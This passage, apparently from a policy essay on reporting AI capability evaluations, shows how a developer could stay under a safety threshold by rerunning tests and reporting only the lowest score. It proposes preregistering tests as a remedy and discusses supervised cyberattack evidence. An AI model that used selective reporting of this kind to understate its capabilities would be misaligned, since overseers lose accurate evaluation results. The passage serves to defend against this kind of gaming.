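A developer that wants to stay below a published threshold could also repeat a test and report only the lowest score. If a model succeeds on 30% of attempts and the developer runs five separate tests of ten attempts each, there is a 55% chance that at least one test will show no more than one success. To prevent this, the developer can tell an outside body in advance which version of the model it will test and how many times, then report every result.

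Finally, requiring success rates in every report could push testers toward whatever is easiest to count. Automated grading already creates a similar pressure, according to the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science. In cybersecurity, OpenAI learned more about GPT-6 Astra from a few supervised attacks on real software than from its automated tests. A reporting standard should allow such evidence if the report describes the conditions and the number of attempts.
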